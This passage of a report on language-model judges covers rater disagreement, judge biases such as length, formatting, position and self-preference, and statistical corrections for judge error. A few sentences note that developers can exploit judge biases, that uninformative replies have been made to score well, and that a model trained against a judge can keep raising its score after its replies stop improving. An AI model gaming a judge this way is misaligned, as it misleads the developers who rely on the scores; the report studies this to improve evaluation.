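To test how much unstable answers matter, Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data. The majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of the prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Labels can therefore depend heavily on which raters are included, but the remaining raters were not necessarily right. The result also concerns harm, and people's values differ more on harm than on whether a recipe is clear. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have real preferences when one reply is plainly better. Their objection applies most to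 replies of similar quality and to sensitive requests, such as requests for emotional support or political advice.

### Are human raters any better?

Defenders of language-model judges can use much of this evidence to argue that a judge is not always wrong when it disagrees with a person, since people misread criteria, overlook errors and disagree with each other on a fifth of clear-cut comparisons. When a rater in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some had probably missed something, but others may have been swayed by a fluent argument, since they saw no equally fluent argument for their original choice.

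The defense is strongest when the alternative is a single hurried rater. Under the simple model used above, in which two people agree 81% of the time, one person matches the majority in 89% of comparisons. GPT-4's 85% agreement with individuals would mean that it matched the majority in about 94%. By that measure, one call to GPT-4 predicted the majority's preference better than one graduate student did.

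The case for using a model judge is weaker when the alternative is a panel of people. The independent errors of many raters tend to cancel out, while a single judge has the same biases in every comparison, and running more prompts does not remove them. Panels can also share a bias, such as the preference for longer replies in AlpacaEval's human data. In that case, a judge can agree closely with the panel because it has the same bias.

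## Which features of a reply sway a judge apart from its usefulness?

A judge's verdict can go wrong in several ways. The judge may not know enough to spot a mistake in a reply, which is an error of competence. Its verdict may vary from one run to the next, which is noise. Or something unrelated to usefulness, such as the reply's length, may consistently sway the verdict in one direction, which is bias. Averaging over hundreds of prompts reduces noise but not bias.

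### How researchers isolate a bias

The usual method is to change one feature of a reply, keep the rest the same and see whether the judge's verdict changes. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, automated this for 12 biases. The judge compares two replies, then compares them again after a language model has edited one, for instance by lengthening it without adding information or by attaching an invented book reference. The judge also repeats some comparisons without an edit, because verdicts sometimes change even when the replies don't.

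That check matters because a judge's verdicts can vary considerably when it repeats the same comparison. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same 29 pairs of replies 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. Consistency was harder to achieve in this test because the replies were similar in quality and the temperature was 1. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the replies between runs, so some of the flips reflect position bias. At a temperature of 0, the two judges' rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

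A stronger judge's verdicts can also vary between runs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' replies to 50 Arena-Hard prompts ten times at a temperature of 0. Two runs disagreed on 6.4% of the prompts on average, but the same model won overall every time. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs reduces this noise but doesn't remove any bias the judge has. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability.

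Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, built the broadest recent test, JudgeBiasBench. They started from pairs in which people had preferred one reply. For most biases, a language model then added the feature under test to the worse reply and removed it from the better one. Their measure is the share of correct verdicts that the change turns into wrong ones:

$$\text{bias sensitivity} = \frac{\text{verdicts correct before and wrong after}}{\text{verdicts correct before}}$$

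The table gives this percentage for five of the 12 biases and for all 12 together.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Assertive tone | Citations | Position | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 10.6 | 7.9 | 11.8 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 25.4 | 12.4 |
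| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 12.9 | 45.8 | 22.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 28.2 | 52.8 | 35.2 |

These percentages overstate the harm to the stronger judges, because the measure doesn't count verdicts that change from wrong to right. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 384 correct verdicts (10.2%) became wrong, but 291 wrong ones became correct, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. Much of that 10.2% is probably noise on pairs of replies that are close in quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%, which noise cannot explain.

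The test may also be too easy, because Zhou, Huang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to discard edited pairs in which the originally better reply no longer seemed better. This removed edits that had changed the quality, but it may also have removed the pairs that a strong judge was most likely to get wrong.

### Position

To measure position bias, Norman and colleagues gave each judge every pair of MT-Bench replies in both orders. Each reply came first once, so an unbiased judge should choose the first reply half the time. Position bias is how far the judge's actual rate is from one half, |P(first reply wins) − 0.5|.

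The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Small and cheap models tended to have a larger bias, but GPT-5.4-mini's was only 0.013, compared with 0.083 for GPT-5.4. Models from the same family can also differ greatly. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 0.125, far larger than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

These numbers are easier to interpret as shares of pairs. Suppose a judge that never declares a tie picks the first reply in both orders for a share *f* of the pairs, and the second reply in both orders for a share *s*. The remaining verdicts are consistent and cancel out, so

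$$\text{position bias} = \frac{|f - s|}{2}$$

A bias of 0.192 means that *f* and *s* differ by 0.384, so the verdict depended on the order alone in at least 38% of the pairs.

The two most biased judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also highly repeatable, with Gemini scoring 0.988. Norman and colleagues call this combination the consistency–bias paradox and recommend checking position bias whenever repeatability is above 0.95.

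By this formula, a judge can have no position bias and still be sensitive to order. If it favors whichever reply comes first in 10% of pairs and whichever comes second in another 10%, its bias is zero, but the order decides a fifth of its verdicts. Norman and colleagues therefore also report how often a verdict changes when the replies switch places. The median rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, where the replies are harder to tell apart. The rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3% for Llama 3.3 70B but fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

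*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the second-largest bias in the other study. The results probably differ because Soumik's judges compared two identical replies and could declare a tie, which is the obvious verdict in that case. Position can affect the verdict more when two replies differ but are about equally good.

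A cautious remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as ties, which doubles the number of judgments. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, Soumik found that this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2%, with smaller and statistically uncertain gains for the other four judges. On LLMBar, a benchmark of pairs in which the worse reply often looks better on the surface, the same method lowered agreement for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points.

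The loss comes from the scoring. Every LLMBar pair has a winner, so a tie is always wrong. A judge that contradicts itself across the two orders is right in one of them, so a single run would get about half of those pairs right by luck. The lower figure is arguably a fairer measure of the judge, but ties leave some pairs undecided, which is a problem for a developer who needs a winner for every pair.

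Averaging a judge's preference over both orders of the two replies avoids forced ties. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested this with 50 open-weight judges. Average accuracy rose on seven of eight benchmarks. It fell from 48.3% to 45.6% on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the longer reply is usually the wrong choice, because position bias had partly hidden the judges' preference for longer replies.

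### Has length bias nearly vanished?

Norman and colleagues also report that length bias has become very small. They correlated the difference in length between two replies with the judge's verdict, and the correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that developers no longer need to treat length as a leading concern with ordinary pairwise prompts, but caution that they tested only one prompt.

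In the older AlpacaEval experiment, by contrast, Dubois and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 Turbo for more detail raised its win rate against its own ordinary replies to 64.3%. When they asked it to be as concise as possible, its win rate fell to 22.9%.

The correlation between a reply's length and how often it wins reflects both the judge's bias toward length and any other differences between long and short replies in the set of pairs. Suppose the longer replies in a benchmark are slightly worse, so that a judge with no length bias would choose them 40% of the time. A bias that adds ten percentage points raises this to 50%, and the correlation is zero even though the judge is biased. Conversely, if the longer replies are more complete, an unbiased judge will show a positive correlation.

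Deliberately changing a reply's length can reveal a bias that a correlation misses, but it isolates the effect of length only if nothing else changes. Asking for more detail also changes what a reply contains, and some of the added detail may have been useful. The AlpacaEval result therefore shows that developers could raise a score with a simple instruction, but not that the whole rise was due to bias.

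Soumik's experiment comes closer to isolating length. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 replies to nearly three times their length without adding facts. Each judge's score is the share of its verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one, so a judge that ignores padding scores 0. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, both within the range expected by chance for 50 pairs.

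In a second test, the shorter reply was a complete answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time, so even the judges that favored padding could detect missing content.

These results contradict the claim that length bias has nearly disappeared, because some of the same judges appear in both studies. Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of 0.001 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.003, yet both clearly favored padded replies. Qwen3-8B also had a correlation of 0.001, but in JudgeBiasBench, lengthening the worse reply reversed 41% of its correct verdicts.

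The correlations are suspiciously small. People and judges both tend to choose more complete replies, which are usually longer, so even an unbiased judge should show some correlation with length. The calculation may be hiding it. Each pair appears in both orders, and if the length difference changes sign with the order but the verdict does not, the two halves cancel. Either way, a near-zero correlation is weak evidence that a judge ignores length. The interventions used judges from 2025 and earlier, so the newest ones may have improved.

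The best-tested remedy for judges' preference for length is AlpacaEval's length correction, although it also removes credit for length that makes a reply more useful. The correction narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6% and raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's model ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Changing the judge's prompt has been less successful. None of the prompting methods Soumik tried reduced the preference for length in every judge.

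### Formatting and confident style

Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. The judges compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold type and lists. On the same scale from −1 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro favored markdown by 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.68 and Llama 3.3 70B by 0.40. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at 0.10.

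Headings and lists can make a reply easier to use, so a preference for clear formatting is not necessarily a bias. To check this, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap between the people and the judges at the top of that range is too wide to attribute to readability alone.

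Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced the preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. This requires only one call, though a longer one. Adding a rubric and judging the replies in both orders improved some judges' agreement with people on MT-Bench, but Claude's preference for markdown rose to 0.73. A developer can also strip the formatting from all replies before judging. This removes the bias completely, but it also removes any benefit a user would have had from a table or a numbered list of steps.

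Tone can also sway a judge. In JudgeBiasBench, making the worse reply more assertive reversed between 6% and 18% of correct verdicts for the five newer judges in the table, and adding citations or appeals to authority reversed between 3% and 13%. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites experiments by Lee and colleagues in which judges marked replies down for expressing uncertainty, but people did not. This is a serious fault in a measure of helpfulness because a user deciding whether to act on medical or legal information needs to know how certain it is. Training a model on such verdicts may also teach it to sound more certain than it should.

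In LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the worse reply looks better on the surface. The 50 judges that Mukherjee and Sitaram tested did worse than chance on these pairs, even with results averaged over both orders of the replies. Always choosing the shorter reply would have been right 79.9% of the time. Stronger judges do better, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 83.5% of the 200 LLMBar pairs in Soumik's study.

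The judges' internal activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to its output) often contained the information needed to judge well. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier, called a probe, on these activations, and it predicted the human label 84.6% of the time. Part of this accuracy came from cues such as length, but the probe was still 68.6% accurate after they removed the influence of nine surface features, compared with 50.7% for a control with shuffled labels. A probe requires access to the judge's weights and a set of human labels, and it brought no advantage when judges scored one reply at a time against a rubric.

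Developers who know which features attract a judge can exploit them. Researchers have even made uninformative replies score well.

### Self-preference, or better replies?

A judge's win rate for itself means little without an independent measure of quality. Suppose a judge chooses its own replies over a rival's in 60% of comparisons. If people choose them equally often, the judge is favoring the better model, but if people choose them only 50% of the time, the other ten percentage points may be self-preference.

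*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ratings of their own replies with the ratings other models gave them. Ten models answered 500 Arena-Hard prompts and then judged the replies, including their own. Seven rated themselves higher than the other judges did on average. The largest relative differences were +90% for GLM-4-Flash, which gave itself a win rate of 34% when the others gave it 18%, and −38% for GPT-4o, which gave itself 26% when the others gave it 42%. Both are differences of 16 percentage points.

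These results are evidence against a general rule that models favor themselves, since three of the ten did the opposite. They also show that the choice of judge can shift a model's win rate by 16 percentage points in either direction, but not which judge was right. A model might overrate its replies because it cannot detect its own mistakes, or the other judges might share a preference that its replies don't match.

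Soumik's results also varied, with no consistent tendency for judges to favor their own model family. Studies also disagree about whether self-preference grows with scale. Zhang and colleagues describe it as often stronger in larger and more capable models, while Soumik cites a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues that found no strong link with capability. To settle the question, researchers would need pairs of replies with known correct answers, in which the judge's own reply is sometimes wrong.

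Self-preference is easy to confuse with other biases. In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o-mini favored reply A on 21 of 29 questions, which Yagubyan reports as position bias. But GPT-4o-mini had also written reply A in every pair, and Yagubyan acknowledges that self-preference could explain part of the result.

One proposed cause is familiarity. A model tends to assign high probability to its own phrasing, and it may rate probable text higher even when the text is no better. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, so familiar text has low perplexity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by having judges choose between a right and a wrong answer to a knowledge question, one in English and the other in another language. When the question was in English, most judges leaned toward the English answer whether or not it was correct. Lower perplexity correlated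 with a stronger preference, but only at about −0.3 to −0.4, and the bias toward English remained when both answers were equally familiar. Familiarity probably explains only part of such preferences.

The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different family than the tested models, but this is difficult for a leaderboard that includes every major family. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to pull each judge's ratings toward the group's consensus. On a second set of 100 prompts, judges originally rated themselves between 21% lower and 56% higher than other judges rated them. After the adjustment, the range was 15% lower to 4% higher. The average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The method can make the best judges slightly less accurate, and if most judges share a bias, such as favoring long replies, the consensus will have it too.

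### Leniency towards wrong answers

The biases above mostly affect which of two replies wins. When a judge scores replies one at a time, it can also rate all of them too highly. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a center for educational technology at the National University of Singapore, describes a test in which 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged whether the feedback from all 14 was valid. The judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

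Individual judges differed from these overall figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest rate of any judge, but it also accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%, so a stricter judge is not necessarily more accurate.

Leniency can be hard to notice because most replies from good models are valid. Suppose 90% of a model's replies are valid, and the judge accepts 96% of valid replies and 75% of invalid ones. The judge is right 89% of the time, which looks respectable. But it also makes models look more alike than they are:

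$$\text{share accepted} = 0.96\,v + 0.75\,(1 - v)$$

where *v* is the share of replies that are valid. A model with 90% valid replies gets a score of 93.9%, and one with 60% gets 87.6%. A real difference of 30 percentage points has shrunk to about six.

Judges accept replies that contain mistakes partly because they lack the competence to find them. The bias is that a judge usually accepts a reply when it is unsure. In pairwise judging, this leniency cancels out if it applies equally to both replies, but the judge still has to identify which one is wrong.

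Majority voting helped little in the Singapore study, because most of the judges were lenient in the same way. It reduced the largest error in the estimated quality of any model from 17.6% to 14.8%. When the researchers instead rejected feedback if at least four of the 14 judges objected, the largest error fell to 2.8%. A third method used feedback that people had already checked to estimate how often each judge correctly accepted or rejected feedback, then adjusted the results for those rates. With five sets of human labels, its largest error was 1.2%.

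The veto requires 14 judgments for every reply, and the labels for the third method took about 200 hours of human work. The threshold of four suits these judges and this task, but with stricter judges, or on questions where people reasonably disagree, a minority veto could reject many good replies. Feedback on a faulty program is easier to call valid or invalid than most advice in a chat.

### The wording of the scoring prompt

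Some influences on a score have nothing to do with the reply. Li and colleagues found that other small changes to the prompt, besides reversing the rubric's levels, also altered GPT-4o's scores. On the same test set, replacing the scores 1 to 5 with the letters E to A changed 18.2% of them, and replacing them with Roman numerals changed 16.5%. Smaller judges were usually more sensitive, and 46.2% of Qwen3-8B's scores changed when the rubric ran from 5 to 1.

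Most of these changes were small. With letter grades, GPT-4o's scores moved by an average of 0.21 points on the five-point scale. Some of the movement may be noise, which setting the temperature to 0 reduces but does not remove.

The largest change came from adding a reference answer marked as deserving a 5, which altered 45.5% of GPT-4o's scores. A good reference gives the judge information it did not have, so this change is not necessarily a bias, but scores with and without a reference are not comparable. Li and colleagues began their study after a similar surprise at work, when adding one example of a four-point reply to a prompt for judging a financial assistant shifted the scores of unrelated replies.

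The wording of the judge's prompt can also change which reply wins. Yagubyan wrote two prompts with the same meaning, one of which asked for step-by-step analysis, and tried them on ten questions with two judges. The majority verdict differed in 5 of 20 cases. The pairs were close and each majority came from 20 runs, so chance may account for some of these differences. A developer can average over several wordings, which requires more calls, or keep one prompt fixed. A fixed prompt makes scores comparable over time but preserves any bias from its wording.

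### Training a judge to resist surface features

A more ambitious remedy is to retrain the judge. Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on pairs in which the worse reply was longer, more assertive or otherwise more attractive on the surface, and rewarded it for choosing the better one. Injected biases reversed 26.9% of the model's correct verdicts before training and 10.8% afterwards, compared with 20.7% after training without such pairs. Its accuracy on JudgeBench was slightly lower than after training without them, by 3.7 percentage points.

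But the retrained judge was more accurate on the biased pairs (77.4%) than on the original ones (72.1%). A judge that had learned to ignore surface features should do about equally well on both. In most of the practice and test pairs, the worse reply had the attractive feature, so the judge may have learned to treat that feature as a sign of poor quality. If so, it would underrate a long reply that needs its length or a confident reply that is right.

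Such training also depends on knowing which biases to include. *BiasScope* (2026) describes an automated search for biases that nobody has listed in advance. It also presents a harder version of JudgeBench, built using this search, on which even powerful judges made many errors.

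## Can judge errors change which model looks better, and can they be corrected?

Judge errors that affect two models alike shrink the measured gap between them, but with enough prompts the better model still scores higher. Errors that favor one model can give the worse model the higher score, and adding prompts then only makes the wrong result look more certain.

### How errors on single replies add up

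Suppose a judge marks each reply as good or bad, and a reply counts as truly good if people would call it good. The judge's sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of good replies it accepts. Its specificity, *q*₀, is the share of bad replies it rejects. If a share θ of a model's replies are good, the judge will on average accept a share

$$p = q_1\,\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

A judge about as lenient as those in AICET's study, accepting 96% of good replies and 75% of bad ones, would give a score of 87.6% to a model with 60% good replies and 91.8% to a model with 80%, shrinking a 20-point gap to 4.2 points.

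When the judge has the same error rates for both models, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1, a quantity called Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that accepts good and bad replies equally often, and 0.21 for the lenient judge. Random mistakes also shrink the gap. A judge that gets one verdict in ten wrong, whatever the reply, has a J of 0.8. The better model still scores higher, but a developer using the lenient judge needs about ten times as many prompts to detect the difference as with perfect labels.

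If the weaker model instead writes more fluently, and the judge accepts 95% of its bad replies, its score rises to 95.6%, almost four points above the better model's.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes a case in which judge errors reverse the whole ranking. A judge answers a set of yes-or-no questions, and its answers serve as the key for marking several better models. These models get everything right that the judge gets right, plus some questions that it gets wrong. Each of those extra correct answers contradicts the key and is marked wrong, so more accurate models get lower scores.

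A judge that usually agrees with people can still rank two models in the wrong order. If it agrees with people on 85% of replies, its errors on the rest could all raise or all lower a model's score, shifting it by up to 15 points. Two models' scores could shift in opposite directions, so without further assumptions, only a gap of more than 30 points guarantees the right order. This is the worst case, and in practice some errors cancel out, but leading models often differ by only a few points.

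### Correcting for sensitivity and specificity

Solving the equation above for θ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen introduced this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. In the first example, the formula gives (0.876 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21, or 60%, for the weaker model and 80% for the better one.

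In practice, developers have to estimate the two error rates from a calibration set, a sample of replies that both people and the judge have labeled. Dividing by J magnifies any error in those estimates. If the developer estimates the specificity as 0.30 instead of 0.25, the weaker model's corrected rate becomes 68%, and with an estimate of 0.20 it becomes 48%.

The variance of the corrected rate shows the same problem:

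$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of replies that only the judge has scored, and the calibration set contains *m*₀ bad and *m*₁ good replies. As J approaches zero, the denominator does too, so the uncertainty grows without limit.

With 1,000 judged replies and 100 calibration replies of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the weaker model is about ±22 points. If people instead labeled 200 randomly chosen replies from that model and the developer ignored the judge, the interval would be about ±7 points, so using the lenient judge here makes the estimate less precise. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 would narrow the interval to about ±5 points.

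Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons were easier.

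The correction removed most of the bias on Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

### Combining a few human labels with many judge scores

The correction above uses human labels only to learn how the judge errs. Prediction-powered inference also uses them as direct evidence about the model. The judge scores a large number of replies, people label a random sample of them, and the estimate is

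$$\hat\theta = \bar y_{\text{human}} + \lambda\left(\bar s_{\text{rest}} - \bar s_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

The first term is the average human label in the sample. The bracketed term is the judge's average score on the remaining replies minus its average score on the sample. The weight λ sets how much the judge's scores affect the estimate, and at λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels.

Suppose people accept 62 of 100 sampled replies. The lenient judge accepts 90 of them, but only 87.6% of 10,000 others. The sample was probably a little better than the rest, so the estimate should come down. Multiplying the 2.4-point gap by about 0.46, the best weight for this judge, lowers the estimate from 62% to 60.9%. The judge's leniency doesn't bias the estimate because it raises both of the judge's averages and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

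How much the judge helps depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and people's on the same replies. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the number of human labels that the combined data are worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{N}\right)}$$

where *N*_lab is the number of replies with human labels and *N* the total number of replies. For the lenient judge and the weaker model, ρ² is about 0.10, so 100 human labels are worth about 111. For a judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity, they are worth about 490. Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if it is below 0.2.

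*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compares two models by applying the method to the difference between their scores on each prompt. In its machine translation tests, 95% intervals based on the judge alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Adding human labels brought this close to 95% and gave narrower intervals than human labels alone. The share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and judge score differences, so a judge can rate single replies fairly well and still save few human labels in a comparison. Both models should also answer the same prompts, because giving them different prompts raised the variance of the combined estimate by between 11% and 167% on average on six datasets.

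The method requires people to label a random sample of replies. If a developer has them label only the replies that look suspicious, the estimate can be biased again. Leaderboards that use earlier votes to decide which models to compare next also break the usual sampling assumption. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) presents a modified method for this case.

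### Why a weak judge at most doubles the value of human labels

Dorner and colleagues prove that when a judge is no better at judging than the tested model is at its task, adding the judge's scores can at most halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision. If 1,000 human labels would be enough on their own, at least 500 are still needed, no matter how many judge scores are added.

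The proof first shows that no unbiased method can multiply the value of the labels by more than 1/(1 − ρ²), the limit for prediction-powered inference. It then shows that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time but no more often than the tested model succeeds. Setting ρ² to 0.5 gives a maximum factor of 2.

The second condition is stricter than it sounds, because a judge can agree with people often and still add little information. If 90% of a model's replies are good, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time and provides no information. A more discerning judge could have the same agreement rate if, in every hundred replies, it rejected all ten bad ones and ten good ones. Only half of its rejections would be correct, and combining its scores with 100 human labels would give an estimate at most as precise as one from 180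 human labels alone.

The theorem assumes that human labels and judge verdicts are yes-or-no, that people label a random sample, and that the method uses no other information about the prompts. A similar limit holds for prediction-powered inference when the judge gives probabilities. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the tested model, the limit rises from 2 to 4. Checking a reply against a clear rubric may be much easier than writing it, so the limit may not apply to every helpfulness score.

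It also rarely applies directly to close pairwise comparisons, because each model wins about 50% of the time and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. The gain then depends on how closely the judge matches human choices. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched 68.34% of human preferences in data from Arena. If its errors were evenly balanced, adding its judgments to 100 human votes would be only as informative as having about 115 human votes, for a model with a 50% win rate.

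Dorner and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier and found that yes-or-no verdicts more than doubled the value of the labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 nearly doubled it when judging some models on MT-Bench. Judges have improved since then, but the models they evaluate have improved too.

### When a correction does not carry over

Human labels are expensive, so developers may want to estimate a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the models have different shares of good replies, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model. These rates may differ, because one model's mistakes can be harder to spot than another's.

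In the earlier example, 60% of the fluent model's replies are good, but it scores 95.6%. If the developer corrects that score with error rates measured on the better model, it rises to 98%. The better model's corrected rate is 80%, so the correction widens the fluent model's false lead from 4 points to 18.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a case in real data where judge errors reversed the ranking of two models. Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 points better, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from −49.3 to −19.4. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's.

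Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, but the interval still missed the true gap. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one doesn't guarantee a sound result. On math questions, where the difference in J could have been zero, the shared correction still produced a false gap of 8.9 points between two nearly equal models.

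Training a model against a judge can also make an old correction fail. Reinforcement learning rewards every reply the judge accepts, including bad ones. As the model learns, the judge may miss a larger share of its remaining mistakes, which lowers the judge's specificity. The score can then keep rising after the replies have stopped improving. Error rates measured before training no longer apply, so the developer needs new human labels for the trained model's replies.

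Choosing the highest-scoring version of a model has a similar but milder effect. If a developer tests 20 equally good versions and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the winner's score will on average be almost 4 points too high. Retesting on new prompts reveals this luck but not a bias in the judge. Messing (2026) warns in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that developers can raise benchmark scores by exploiting measurement noise instead of improving their models.

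### Confidence intervals and panels of judges

An ordinary confidence interval reflects the limited number of test prompts. Messing points out that it omits uncertainty from the choice of judge, the wording of the judge's prompt and the temperature, any of which can reverse a conclusion. A developer can include these sources of error by repeating the evaluation with several judges and judge prompts and reporting how much the result varies.

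Official guidance has also begun to address uncertainty, with the US standards agency NIST testing statistical models that account for differences in question difficulty on 22 language models and three benchmarks. This helps with the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of prompts, but a judge's bias needs a separate correction.

Arawjo recommends that people label at least 30 randomly chosen replies for each model and that the developer refine the judge's prompt on different replies. The correction is necessary even when the judge agrees closely with people. In simulations with rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect. This is probably because a consistent judge's scores contain little noise to hide a small bias, so the bias looks like a real difference.

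A panel of judges reduces errors that its members don't share. If every judge's error has the same variance σ² and the correlation between any two judges' errors is *r*, the variance of the average of *k* judges is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right) r\right)$$

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging six judges reduces the error variance by 42%, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than half. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the judges share.

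Arawjo shows how judge errors can mislead a careful researcher. Six judges from six providers scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their averaged scores agreed well with human ratings (a weighted kappa of 0.66). The panel found a highly significant difference in quality between topics (*p* = 0.00019), but trained human raters had found no significant difference (*p* = 0.47). Prediction-powered inference with 30 human-rated essays per topic removed the false finding (*p* = 0.31). The study compared essay topics, but judges could favor one chat model's style in the same way.

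Panels are still useful for finding faults before people start labeling. When DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested an AI coach for dental hygiene students in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, one judge reported invented facts that no other judge could find. The researchers use agreement between judges only to select candidates for expert review.

### Limiting a bias without human labels

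Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, propose a method for limiting judge bias that needs no human labels. They change something that should not matter, such as a reply's formatting, and measure how much the judge's scores change. They then pull all the scores toward a central value and add random noise. This guarantees that, with high probability, a change of the tested kind will move the scores by no more than a chosen amount. With four judges on Arena-Hard, the adjusted scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

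The guarantee covers only the replies tested and biases no larger than those measured. It limits how much scores move but doesn't limit how far they are from the truth, so a judge that gave every reply the same score would satisfy it. The theorem also allows any smaller amount of noise, so the noise is not essential. Most of the protection comes from compressing the scores, which also makes real differences between models look smaller.

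### The human label as the target

Corrections based on human labels estimate how the people who supplied the labels would have judged all the replies. Lee and colleagues explicitly treat the human label as the truth and assume that people have settled any disagreements. If the raters prefer confident answers and can't check the facts, even a perfect correction will reproduce that preference. The corrected score can have a narrow, statistically sound interval without measuring whether the replies helped anyone.

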